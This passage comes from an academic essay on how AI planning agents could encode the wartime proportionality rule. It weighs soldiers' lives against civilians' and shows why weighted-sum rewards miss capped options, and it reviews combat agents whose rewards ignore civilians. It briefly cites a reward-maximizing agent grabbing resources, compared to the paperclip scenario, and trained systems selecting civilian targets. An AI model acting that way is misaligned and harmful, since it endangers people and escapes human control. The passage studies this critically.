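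Bohrer and Osiel dispute Luban's further assumption that close combat adds little to soldiers' risk because they have armor, training and medics. They point out that the enemy may deliberately hunt soldiers down and that soldiers face punishment if they run away. This is a fair point about the size of L, but it doesn't show that s should exceed c.

Their other objection is more serious for the formula. Suppose the enemy is firing mortars at the attacker's towns, and a raid would take longer to stop them than a bomb. If three of the attacker's civilians die during the delay, choosing the raid leads to five civilian deaths instead of two. The bomb then leads to only 15 more civilian deaths than the raid, so the ratio at which the two plans tie falls from 3.6 to 3. H counts only the civilians whom the attack itself kills, so a designer would have to add those who die during the delay. Levy (2019),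 in *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, notices the same conflict when casualty-averse states hold back from fighting, which makes their soldiers safer but gives their own civilians less protection.

### Responsibility and loyalty

In Jeff McMahan's *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, one possible justification for harming people is that they are responsible for making some harm unavoidable. Philosophers call such people liable to harm, meaning that harming them doesn't wrong them. McMahan has long argued that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are often liable in this way, while those who fight against them usually aren't.

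On this view, s depends on which side is the aggressor. If the five soldiers belong to an aggressor and the civilians have done nothing, the aggressor can't shift the danger onto the civilians to save its soldiers, so s/c should be close to zero. If the soldiers are resisting aggression, neither group is liable and the ratio could start at one. A program that followed McMahan, like one that followed Hurka on military advantage, would need an input for whose cause is just, which is not a factor in the law.

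Seth Lazar defends the moral weight of loyalty, including what soldiers owe each other. As Luban reconstructs the argument, if humanitarian intervention is ever right, a general duty to protect strangers can outweigh the duty not to harm innocent people. A special duty to protect one's own people can be stronger than that general duty, so it can also outweigh the duty not to harm. Luban replies that an army choosing between a bomb and a raid can both protect its people and spare foreigners by choosing the raid.

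Luban's answer works for protecting the home population but not for comrades, because the raid kills five of them. Lazar's argument has a different weakness when applied to comrades. Humanitarian intervention shows that protecting people can justify harming innocent people when it stops a massacre, but it doesn't follow that saving five comrades justifies killing 18 more civilians. The argument supports a ratio above one but doesn't show that the ratio can reach 3.6.

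The table translates each view into a restriction on s/c for this choice, assuming that the civilians are foreigners outside the attacker's control:

| View | Restriction on s/c | Choice | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasher and Yadlin | higher than any fixed number | bomb | responsibility for the mixing; the opposite ranking for the state's own civilians |
| Margalit and Walzer | the same as for the army's own civilians | raid, if the army would send it for them | the intention not to kill; the exemption for suicidal risks |
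| Luban | at most one | raid | how much risk each soldier runs |
| McMahan | near zero for an unjust attacker, perhaps one for a just defender | raid | differences in responsibility between individuals |
| Lazar | above one, by an unknown amount | unclear | who the soldiers are to each other |

### Rates that people and governments apply

A designer who can't settle the ethics might look for the ratio people already use to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Luban put this question to a few American officers who had fought in Iraq and worked on military ethics at West Point. One was unsure whether soldiers must value their own lives less than civilians' lives, but insisted that they must not value them more. Luban admits that career officers who teach ethics aren't typical soldiers.

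The general public can be far less protective of foreigners. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a fictional war with Iran. The United States could march on Tehran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 percent of respondents preferred it to the march. Among other respondents, who were told it would kill two million, about 48 percent still preferred it. When the alternative to the march was conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians, about 67 percent chose the bombing.

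If both plans win the war equally well, someone who accepts 100,000 civilian deaths to save 20,000 soldiers acts as though s/c were above 5. For someone who accepts two million deaths, s/c would have to be above 100. But multiplying the toll by 20 changed the result by only about eight points, so many of these people probably weren't trading lives at any particular rate. They were also judging a deliberate attack on a city, which the law forbids however many soldiers it would save.

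By contrast, the curve that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to answers about an invented country implies a ratio between about 0.4 and 0.8. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but loyalty probably explains some of the gap. In a survey about a fictional American operation in Afghanistan, Americans were less willing to risk their soldiers to protect foreign civilians than American ones, a distinction that Margalit and Walzer reject.

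Other surveys find more concern for foreigners. *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* reports four experiments in the United States and Britain, in which support for an operation fell as the civilian death toll rose. In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, 3,000 Americans judged attacks and strategies with varying features. They preferred attacks on combatants and tried to limit harm to foreign civilians. Neither finding gives a ratio between civilian deaths and own losses, because people who dislike civilian deaths may dislike losing soldiers much more. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel, and point out in *Inconstant Care* how little researchers knew about how citizens balance the two.

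Economists have put a price on soldiers' risk of death by studying the choices soldiers make. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (2021), by Kyle Greenberg, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, covers 430,000 American soldiers who decided whether to reenlist between 2002 and 2010, while bonuses and the risk of death varied. It estimates an average value of a statistical life between $500,000 and $900,000, so a typical soldier would accept an additional one-in-a-thousand chance of dying for $500 to $900. Estimates from American civilian jobs are roughly ten times as high.

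Dividing the military figure by the civilian one would give an s/c of about 0.1, but a planning program shouldn't use that ratio. The military figure reflects how much pay soldiers want for taking a risk, rather than what a commander owes them, and people who mind danger less are probably more likely to stay in the army. The method also gives strange results for foreign civilians. Poorer people can't pay as much for safety, so it would assign an Afghan villager a much lower c than an American, raising the ratio simply because the villager is poor.

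Governments' tactics reveal a little about their rates. In Kosovo, NATO aircraft bombed from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and NATO lost nobody in combat. Flying high reportedly made the bombing less precise and killed more civilians than flying low would have. Luban puts the civilian deaths at more than a thousand and perhaps several thousand, while the ICTY committee used a figure of about 500.

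Zero deaths on one side and at least 500 on the other don't show that NATO's ratio was infinite. To infer the ratio, we would need to know how much flying low would have changed each total. If it would have spared 50 civilians and killed ten aircrew, NATO acted as though s/c were above 5. If it would have killed only one airman, the ratio would be above 50. Nobody knows these numbers, since NATO fought the war only once. The allies may also have worried that losing pilots would turn voters against the war, in which case their choice is weak evidence of how they valued a pilot's life.

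The rate can also change within a single war. In 2009, NATO forces in Afghanistan shifted from relying heavily on air support toward winning over the population. Commanders asked troops for "courageous restraint", which meant accepting more danger to spare civilians. According to Bohrer and Osiel, military casualties rose, allied publics pressed for withdrawal, and the coalition returned to air power. By one count they cite, it flew 50 percent more attack sorties after General David Petraeus took command in mid-2010 than in the same period of 2009. An agent trained on operations from the period of restraint would have learned a lower s/c than one trained on the later operations, though it's hard to believe that the right rate changed that quickly.

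Even a stable, carefully measured rate wouldn't show what the rate should be. The Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey were deciding about Iranian lives, and no Iranians took part. Loyalty to comrades has a similar problem as a basis for the rate. When the ethicist Michael Gross asked 19 Israeli medics whom they would treat first, ten chose their comrade over an enemy or allied soldier, even if the comrade was less badly hurt. Luban replies that if such feelings settled the matter, an army could reduce what it owes to civilians by training its soldiers to care more about one another. Someone who defends a ratio of 5 has to give a reason other than its popularity, as Kasher and Yadlin do for their ranking.

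### Sending machines instead

If robots carry out the raid and no soldier is in danger, L falls from 5 to 0 and s no longer affects the comparison. The raid then scores 10 − 2c and the large bomb 10 − 20c, so the raid wins at any positive c. Kasher and Yadlin could no longer justify the bombing as a way to protect soldiers. Margalit and Walzer would presumably be satisfied with the raid, although they judge soldiers' intentions by their willingness to accept risk, and no soldier would face any.

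Machines also make more precautions feasible. A robot can enter a building and hold its fire until it has seen who is inside, which might be too much to ask of a person. In 2011 Luban set aside as science fiction the idea of drones that distinguish fighters from civilians better than soldiers at close range. That seems less far-fetched now that small drones can fly through a window. But telling fighters from civilians is as hard with a drone that strikes from a distance as with a bomber. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* treats this problem as a central challenge in fighting insurgents. Removing the crew lowers H only if the army uses the machine to get closer or wait longer.

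Lost machines belong in M, as lost equipment. If a programmer gave machines the same weight as soldiers, the agent would kill up to s/c civilians to save one machine, which is five civilians when c = 0.1 and s = 0.5. L may still be above zero, because people have to launch and recover the machines, and soldiers may have to hold the ground afterwards.

An L of zero also makes more attacks worthwhile. At the same weights, an attack that gains 3 units but kills ten civilians and five of the agent's own soldiers scores 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the agent does not attack. If machines replace the soldiers, the same attack scores 2, and the agent kills ten civilians it would have spared had its soldiers been at risk.

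## What a weighted sum can and cannot express

If no soldiers or machines are close enough to raid the command post, the planners can only use the large bomb (A), use the small bomb (B) or not attack (C). A commander who refuses any attack that would probably kill more than 10 civilians would choose the small bomb, because the large one would kill 20 and the small one still gains something. A program that maximizes a weighted sum can't choose the small bomb here, whatever value the designer gives c.

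### Why no weight selects the small bomb

The reason is easier to see in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a separate score for each goal. Hayes and colleagues describe a decision process with the usual set of possible situations, available actions, probabilities of moving from one situation to another after an action, probabilities of starting in each situation, and a discount factor. But the reward after each action is a vector, meaning a list of numbers. For the planning agent, the list would contain military advantage, civilian deaths and own losses, with the last two counting against a plan. The value of a policy is then also a vector, containing the expected total for each score.

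The scores (M, H, L) are (10, 20, 0) for the large bomb, (4, 10, 0) for the small bomb and (0, 0, 0) for no attack. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. For example, the large bomb dominates an attack that gains 10 units and kills 25 civilians. The Pareto front contains every plan that no other plan dominates. All three options are on it, because more military advantage always comes with more civilian deaths.

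A weighted sum, or linear scalarization, picks a plan from this front. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls linear scalarizations "by far the most popular" way of combining scores in problems of this kind. Here is what they do at the command post:

| Option | R | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large bomb | 10 − 20c | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| B, small bomb | 4 − 10c | 1 | −1 | −3 |
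| C, no attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When c is below 0.5, the large bomb scores higher than the small one. When c is above 0.5, not attacking scores higher than the small bomb, and at exactly 0.5 both do. A shorter proof that the small bomb never scores highest uses the average of the scores for the large bomb and not attacking. That average is 5 − 10c, which is always one more than the small bomb's score, so at least one of the two must score higher than the small bomb. Bringing back the raid wouldn't help, because adding an option can't make the small bomb score highest.

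On a graph of advantage against civilian deaths, a straight line from no attack to the large bomb passes through 5 units at 10 deaths. The small bomb gains only 4 units at 10 deaths, which leaves a dent in the front below the line. If it gained 6 units, it would be above the line, and the weighted sum would select it whenever c was between 0.4 and 0.6. A front without dents is called convex. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for options on the front that no set of weights can select.

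Dents appear when a half measure achieves less than half the result. This may well be common in war, since a half-destroyed command post might keep working. Problems that combine many separate choices, such as which of 30 targets to attack, can have a huge number of unsupported options. According to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025), this number may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

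The large bomb kills two civilians per unit of advantage and the small bomb kills 2.5, so a limit on that ratio, like the tests in some proposed targeting software, can't rule out the large bomb without also ruling out the small one. Someone who ranks the small bomb first must therefore want a fixed limit on civilian deaths or believe that each additional death matters more than the last. The second view can be expressed without a cap by scoring plans as M − 0.03·H², which gives the large bomb −2, the small bomb 1 and no attack 0. Both views seem reasonable, but fixed weights on M and H can't represent either one at this command post.

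### Tossing a coin instead

Defenders of the weighted sum can fairly reply that choosing at random between the large bomb and no attack does better on average than the small bomb. If the army tosses a fair coin, the average result is (5, 10, 0), which is one more unit of advantage for the same number of deaths. Over 100 similar command posts, tossing the coin each time would gain about 500 units and using the small bomb 400, with about 1,000 civilian deaths either way. Hayes and colleagues report a general version of this result. If random choices are allowed, then for any plan on the front, some mixture of the plans that win under some set of weights does at least as well.

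If only the campaign totals matter, this reply is correct and the small bomb is a worse plan. But the commander's cap applies to each attack. At about half of the command posts, the army would drop a bomb that it expects to kill 20 people, and those attacks would exceed the cap even though the army spares everyone at the other half.

The planners know how the coin landed before they launch anything, and by then they expect 20 deaths. Article 57 requires them to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, so it doesn't help to argue that H is already an average and that the expected toll before the toss is 10. Uncertainty about whether a family is at home is different, because the planners may have no way to resolve it before the attack.

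Random choice is unacceptable in some civilian settings too. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object if a program picked their medicine at random. They add that nobody should consider a policy with some chance of opening a dam's gates and flooding a town, even if its other outcomes are optimal.

Maximizing the weighted sum doesn't lead the agent to toss the coin, either, unless someone adds an instruction to do so. At c = 0.5 the large bomb and no attack tie, so alternating between them scores no higher than always choosing one. At any other value of c, the agent makes the same choice every time.

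### What experiments find

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested weighted sums in a simple game where an agent steers a submarine toward treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, but each step subtracts a point. The version used has ten optimal trade-offs on a front with a dent. Across 11 settings of the weights, the trained agents found only two of the ten, the nearest treasure and the farthest.

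They also tried Chebyshev scalarization, which judges a plan by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. At the command post, the ideal is 10 units of advantage and no deaths. The small bomb gains 6 units less than that and kills 10 people. If each death has a weight of 0.6, its largest weighted shortfall is 6, compared with 12 for the large bomb and 10 for no attack, so the rule picks the small bomb. In theory such a rule can reach every plan on the front, according to *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), but the calculation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

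In the submarine game, though, the Chebyshev agents found only three of the ten trade-offs. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps track of many trade-offs at once instead of using weights, found nine. In a second game with three goals, Shah and Jeewa trained agents with 64 weight settings, and the weighted sum found three more solutions than Chebyshev. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the second game because the game has too many combinations of situations and actions.

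The training process explains some of these failures. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated control tasks, the changes that would improve different goals conflicted in 36 to 53 percent of training steps. When the program added the scores together early, these conflicts canceled out 60 to 65 percent of the learning signal. The paper's method keeps the goals separate for longer and applies the weights late. It found better and broader sets of trade-offs than earlier methods, even though it still uses a weighted sum. Better training can recover options that a weighted sum is able to reach, but it can't help with the small bomb, because no choice of weights gives that option the highest total.

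Changing the formula only partly solves the problem of dents in the front. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarization handled non-convex fronts better than weighted sums did, but still had trouble when the front also had gaps. None of these experiments used military plans, so they don't show how many real options a planning agent would miss.

### When a single reward can do the job

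A designer might hope to find a cleverer reward that isn't a weighted sum but still gives the agent one number at a time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that this hope usually fails. Their theorem concerns rules that rank policies by their expected totals on several scores. If a single Markovian reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the scores produces it too. (A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action, not on anything that happened earlier.)

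The theorem holds the decision process fixed, so the designer can't change the situations, actions, probabilities or discount factor. It also requires the reward to rank every policy in the right order, not just to put the right one first. Without that requirement the question is trivial because, as Skalse and Abate note, for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, some reward makes it optimal. A designer could get the small bomb by giving one point for using it and nothing for anything else, but would then have already solved the problem and wouldn't need the agent. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must also compare imperfect policies correctly.

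Apart from a few degenerate cases, the theorem shows that no single Markovian reward can express several natural goals, such as giving strict priority to avoiding civilian harm, or gaining as much advantage as possible while keeping average civilian deaths under a limit. The theorem resembles a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that if a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its score must be a weighted sum of the members' scores. Here, the three values take the place of the members.

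A reward function can express some further goals if the designer changes the description of the situation. Suppose the agent's score for a whole campaign is M − 0.03·H², where H is the campaign's total civilian deaths. The penalty for the next death then depends on how many people have already died, and a Markovian reward cannot depend on that number. A second theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that no such reward can express the standard formulas of this shape. But if the designer adds a running death toll to the description, the reward can include the right penalty for each death. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the general recipe, which is to reward each step by how much it changes the score of the entire history so far. The agent, or whoever calculates its reward, may then need a complete memory of that history.

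The recipe doesn't work for a limit on average deaths, because a single history can't show whether the average is within the limit. Such a limit also breaks the independence condition, under which an equal chance of cancellation shouldn't change which plan is better. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* demonstrates this with an abstract example, but the command post example shows it too. With a limit of 10 deaths on average, only the small bomb is acceptable. Now suppose bad weather gives each attack a 50 percent chance of being cancelled. The large bomb then averages 5 units and 10 deaths, which is within the limit, and the small bomb averages 2 units and 5 deaths. The large bomb now ranks first, although a chance of bad weather seems like a poor reason to prefer it.

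### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) are much more optimistic about single rewards. *Reward is enough* proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. To minimize its hunger, for instance, a squirrel has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them and cope with other squirrels. They regard multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases, and argue that a solution to the general problem would also cover them.

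Peter Vamplew and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this gets the relationship backwards. A single reward is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also works for single rewards, but the reverse isn't true. They add that weighted sums can't reach options in a dent in the Pareto front, and that an agent trained on one combined number can't easily adapt when people change their priorities. They also raise a safety concern about an example from Silver and colleagues, in which an agent gets a point for each round pebble it collects and ends up building a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which an AI consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

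The two groups are partly addressing different questions. A single reward could be enough to produce seeing, remembering and planning even if it can't express a commander's cap. Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's second theorem. But in Silver and colleagues' account, the reward comes from the environment, which can respond to the whole history, so the reward needn't be Markovian.

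The reply by Vamplew and colleagues is more relevant to a planning agent, because a defence ministry would want a particular trade-off between lives and military gains, and general intelligence doesn't supply one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies can be characterized by some vector reward, but *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that vector rewards can't express every task either.

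### Thresholds in order of priority

Ranking the goals instead of weighting them is one way to get the small bomb. This is called a lexicographic ordering, and it works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. If civilian deaths came first, the agent would never bomb the command post, because a single expected death would matter more than any military gain.

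Thresholded lexicographic ordering is less extreme. The agent first compares plans on civilian deaths but treats every plan with 10 or fewer as equal. This rules out the large bomb and leaves the small bomb tied with no attack. The agent then picks the small bomb because it has the greater military advantage. If the raid were available, the designer could insert own losses as the second goal. The agent would still pick the small bomb if the threshold were three soldiers, because the raid would exceed it, but would pick the raid if the threshold were five.

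The weakness is the same as with a casualty cut-off in the reward, because deaths below the threshold carry no penalty. A designer could reduce the problem by grouping military advantage into bands and, within a band, having the agent choose the target with the fewest civilian deaths. In the earlier choice between a bridge (10 units, 12 deaths) and a fuel depot (9 units, 4 deaths), a threshold of 15 deaths permits both attacks. If 9 and 10 fall in the same band, the agent attacks the depot, as Article 57(3) requires when the advantages are similar. But similar advantages can also fall in different bands. If the bands are 7 to 9 and 10 to 12, the agent attacks the bridge.

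Non-linear rules are harder to learn when chance affects the outcome. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, studied this in a small problem where agents had to find the policy with the best average outcome under such a rule. The standard algorithm didn't find it reliably. Giving the agent statistics from its past attempts helped, but it still didn't succeed every time. Another method was guaranteed to find the right policy but couldn't scale to more complex problems. The problem is hard because an agent partway through an operation sees only what can still happen from there, while the average also depends on what it would have done if its luck had been different.

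### Limits and the price they imply

Constrained optimization maximizes one score while keeping the others within limits. When the planners have a short list of plans, they can delete every plan that would kill more than 10 civilians and then score the rest. The small bomb then has the highest weighted sum, provided that c is below 0.4. *Quantum Approximate Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) shows the same method on a simplified graph, where setting a minimum for each goal leaves only the option that the weighted sum missed. This method also avoids the weakness of a bare threshold, because c still penalizes deaths below the cap.

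In a long campaign, the agent may have far too many policies to list. The usual approach is to set a limit on average deaths and enforce it with a penalty per death, called a multiplier. The multiplier starts at zero, so the agent uses the large bomb. This causes 20 deaths, which is over the limit of 10, so the algorithm raises the multiplier. Once it passes 0.5 units per death, the agent stops attacking. Deaths are now below the limit, so the algorithm lowers the multiplier. It settles around 0.5, with the agent switching between the large bomb and no attack, as in the coin toss, and never trying the small bomb.

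The multiplier still shows the rate at which the limit trades military advantage against civilian deaths. If the commander allowed one more death on average, the agent could use the large bomb 5 percentage points more often and gain half a unit of advantage. The limit therefore implies a rate of half a unit per death, even if the commander had refused to name a rate. The implied rate also depends on the target. If the large bomb gained 40 units instead of 10, the same limit would imply 2 units per death. The rate varies here because of which bombs happen to be available, and nobody has judged that a life should count for four times as much. Someone who thinks the rate should vary between operations might still welcome this.

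### Letting a person choose from several plans

The agent can also learn many policies and leave the choice between them to a person. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mining company considering a gamble that might pay off hugely but might also leave it unable to fulfill its contracts. A rule against breaking contracts might be too rigid, because managers would accept a breach if the payoff were large enough. Subtracting the contractual penalty from the reward leaves out the damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. They suggest training a policy for each of many possible values of that damage, showing the managers what each policy would do, and letting them decide.

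An officer at the command post would see a table of plans with separate figures for M, H and L, so no one would have to fix c and s in advance. *Scalar reward is not enough* adds a review cycle, in which people check the results of the chosen policy and then adjust the choice, the training or the list of goals.

The table contains only the plans that the search finds. If the program searches by trying many values of c, the officer will see the plans for the large bomb and for no attack but never the one for the small bomb, and won't know that anything is missing. The table can also be too long to use. Hayes and colleagues note that the Pareto front often contains infinitely many policies, so the program may have to narrow the list by asking the officer to compare a few plans and estimating their preferences from the answers. Those answers help the program estimate an exchange rate after all.

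### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

If a rule isn't a weighted sum, the designer has to decide when to apply it. For example, two attacks might each gain 10 units and have an H of 5. The first will certainly kill five civilians. The second has a 1 percent chance of setting off hidden explosives and killing 500, and otherwise kills nobody.

Suppose that the designer scores plans by M − 0.03·H²:

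| | Five certain deaths | 1% chance of 500 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the average outcome | 9.25 | 9.25 |
| Average of the scores | 9.25 | −65 |

In the first row, the program averages the deaths and then applies the formula, so both attacks get the same score. In the second row, it applies the formula to each possible outcome and then averages the scores. The disaster scores −7,490, and even a 1 percent chance of it makes the second attack score far below not attacking. A weighted sum would give the same result whether the program averaged before or after applying it.

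Hayes and colleagues call the first approach scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. They recommend the first when results over many repetitions matter, and the second when each occasion matters by itself. For example, the first suits a commuter whose employer lets an early day make up for a late one, while the second suits a commuter who is fined for every late arrival. The people who live beside a target will probably go through the attack only once, so the second approach, averaging the scores, seems more appropriate for civilian harm. The proportionality rule doesn't clearly settle this, because it doesn't specify whether a small chance of 500 deaths weighs the same as five certain deaths.

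A designer who cares mainly about disasters could use conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1 percent, the risky attack averages 500 deaths and the other attack five. Vamplew and colleagues suggest training policies for several levels of caution and letting a person pick one. But averaging the scores makes learning harder, because many algorithms rely on separating the reward so far from the reward to come, and a formula like M − 0.03·H² doesn't separate that way.

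### How one attack pays for another

A weighted sum does separate, which makes it convenient for long campaigns but also lets a good attack make up for a bad one. Take two attacks with c at 0.5 and no own losses, where the second is possible only after the first:

| | M | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 1 | 9 | −3.5 |
| Second attack | 9 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 5 |

By itself, the first attack kills nine people for one unit of advantage, so it scores below zero and the agent rejects it. But if the first attack makes the second possible, the total is 5 and the agent carries out both.

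This isn't necessarily wrong, because planners may judge the attack as a whole. If these two attacks belong to one operation, planners would compare 10 deaths with 10 units under the law, as the agent does. But the agent combines the attacks even if they belong to different operations. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would still launch the first attack if the second came 88 steps later, perhaps in a different part of the war. The Quebec experts wanted an operation to have defined limits, and a discount factor doesn't set any.

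Without discounting, the agent launches the first attack if the chance of a second is above 41 percent. If the second then turns out to be impossible, nine civilians have died for one unit of advantage. A commander can have the same bad luck, but would first have had to argue that the two attacks were connected.

Officers might also count the connection twice. If they rate the first attack at 5 units instead of 1 because it opens the way to the second, the total rises from 5 to 9, although nothing about the attacks has changed. When the agent adds up rewards over time, M for each attack should exclude the rewards from later attacks.

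A designer could require every attack to score above zero without counting the rewards from later ones, but this would also block strikes that make sense only as part of an operation. Alternatively, officers could mark which attacks belong together, and the program could require each group to score above zero. The agent would then launch the first attack only if an officer had grouped it with the second.

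## Programs that have tried to compute proportionality

### What combat agents reward

A limit on civilian deaths works only if the agent counts them, and many published combat agents don't. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to command an armored task force in a version of the video game StarCraft II adapted for military research. No part of the agent's reward refers to civilians. The agent gains 10 points for each enemy unit it destroys and loses 10 for each of its own units that the enemy destroys. In one scenario, where the task force has to cross a dry riverbed, each unit also earns 10 points by crossing and loses 10 by retreating.

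Even this simple reward fixes how much each outcome counts against the others. A unit that crosses the riverbed and then dies receives a net reward of zero, the same as one that stays put, so sending a unit across to its death yields a positive reward if it destroys a single enemy unit first.

Newer agents don't count civilians either. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes an unfinished prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that would suggest plans to the leaders of small units within six hours. It trains in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at an Army training center in California, where two squads of about ten soldiers fight each other. These are its rewards:

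| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad eliminated | +5 |
| Own squad eliminated | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each own soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Moving closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Moving away from the enemy | −0.0008 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −0.002 |

The agent loses points for walking into a wall but would lose none for shooting a villager. The reward also does little to discourage losses in the agent's own squad. If the agent eliminates all ten enemies and loses nine soldiers, it scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5, ignoring movement. If it avoids the fight until time runs out, it scores 0.

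The small movement rewards also set an exchange rate between movement and soldiers' deaths. One step toward the enemy and one step back together earn 0.0012 points, so an agent that does this 417 times offsets the penalty for a soldier's death. Corbett mentions a small penalty for every step, which isn't among the listed rewards and might remove the incentive to do this.

Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, built an agent for the Marine Corps that gains a point for each point of damage it does and loses one for each point it takes. A unit starts with 100 points of strength. If the map has one city, holding it earns 24 points per phase, and each turn has two phases, so holding the city for two and a half turns earns more than losing a whole unit takes away. The score counts holding the city but not harm to the people who live there. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement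 Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) rewards a drone for reaching its destination and penalizes it for entering an enemy's detection range. Its reward has no term for civilian harm either.

Four published systems are a small sample, and classified ones may be different. Omitting the civilian harm term, H, also makes some sense in a simulation with no civilians, because H would be zero whatever the agent did. But an agent trained in an empty village never learns how its tactics affect residents. Adding H to the reward would fix this only if the designers also put civilians into the simulation and retrained the agent.

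Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman model attacks on insurgent strongholds with an objective that includes both government losses and civilian casualties. *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) cites this earlier model but considers only military goals, such as maximizing enemy losses or the army's own survivors, when studying how to divide an army between battles. When the goal is to maximize survivors, it has to require that every unit fights, since otherwise the best plan is not to fight.

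In *HASARD* (2025), a set of shooting-game tasks for testing safe learning methods, a task called "Collateral Damage" counts the neutral characters that the agent kills. It records these deaths separately from the reward, as a designer would need to do to set a limit on civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests how language models behave in simulated military decisions. It also keeps its measures separate, including the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, and the average number on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as railways. These measures count strikes, so hitting an empty clinic counts the same as hitting a full hospital.

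### How normalization hides an exchange rate

A designer who includes casualties has to combine them with quantities in other units. One way is to normalize each quantity, dividing it by the largest value it could reach so that it runs from 0 to 1, and then weight them all equally. The divisors help determine how much of one quantity offsets a given amount of another, so this method is less neutral than it looks.

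The wildfire agent in *Brittle by Design?* is a good example because the study publishes its divisors. The agent's score starts at 1 and falls by

0.25 × (burnt area / maximum area + cost / maximum cost + emissions / maximum emissions + deaths / population)

The maximums differ by region. The table shows how much of each other loss lowers the score by as much as one death does:

| Region | Population | Burnt area | Cost | Emissions |
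|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, California | 300,000 | 0.03 hectares | €0.64 million | 0.44 tonnes of CO₂ |
| Pyrenees | 10,000 | 0.99 hectares | €1.75 million | 236 tonnes of CO₂ |
| Salamis, Greece | 6,000 | 0.69 hectares | €2.33 million | 119 tonnes of CO₂ |

One death in the Pyrenees lowers the score as much as 30 deaths in Palisades, because Palisades has 30 times as many people. A death in Palisades lowers the score less than half a tonne of carbon dioxide does, which presumably nobody intended. If the fire escapes the region, the score drops by a full point, four times the penalty for all residents dying.

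These rates may cause few problems in the study itself, because the agent never chooses between regions and containing a fire usually saves people, land and money together. The study calls the score notional and notes that designers must work out the reward again for each new kind of mission. It also warns of trained systems "selecting civilian targets in military missions".

The same method would cause more trouble at the command post, where the values conflict. Suppose a designer divides military advantage by its maximum of 10, civilian deaths by the local population N, and own losses by the size of the attacking force F. With equal weights, the score is

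M/10 − H/N − L/F

Multiplying everything by 10 doesn't change the ranking and gives the familiar formula, with c = 10/N and s = 10/F. The ratio s/c is therefore N/F, the number of residents divided by the number of soldiers. With a force of 500, a soldier's death counts as much as two civilian deaths in a village of 1,000 people and as much as 20 in a town of 10,000. The program therefore chooses the raid in the village and the large bomb in the town, although each plan would kill the same number of people in both places.

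This conflicts with the view of most of the Quebec experts that a civilian life weighs the same everywhere. Using the same divisors for every target would remove the difference between the village and the town, but the divisors would still set a rate of exchange between deaths and the other values. The simplest way to check that rate is to add one death to a plan and see how much each other value would have to change to restore the score.

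### A veto on lethal actions

In the 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a component that checks every lethal action a robot chooses before the robot carries it out. The governor applies constraints from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the robot may fire only if at least one constraint requires the action and none forbids it. The governor also compares weapons and firing positions to find a combination that can destroy the target without causing more civilian harm than the target's military importance would justify.

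The governor's main advantage over a penalty in the reward is that a high score can't override it. If the designers allowed up to 15 civilian deaths for this command post, the governor would block the large bomb and permit the small one, which no value of c achieves.

But if the permitted harm depends on the target's importance, somebody has to decide how much harm each level of importance justifies. Those decisions again set an exchange rate, although it can follow a schedule instead of being constant. The governor also depends on the robot's perception. A constraint against shooting civilians doesn't protect a farmer whom the robot has classified as a fighter.

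### Three formulas for the legal tests

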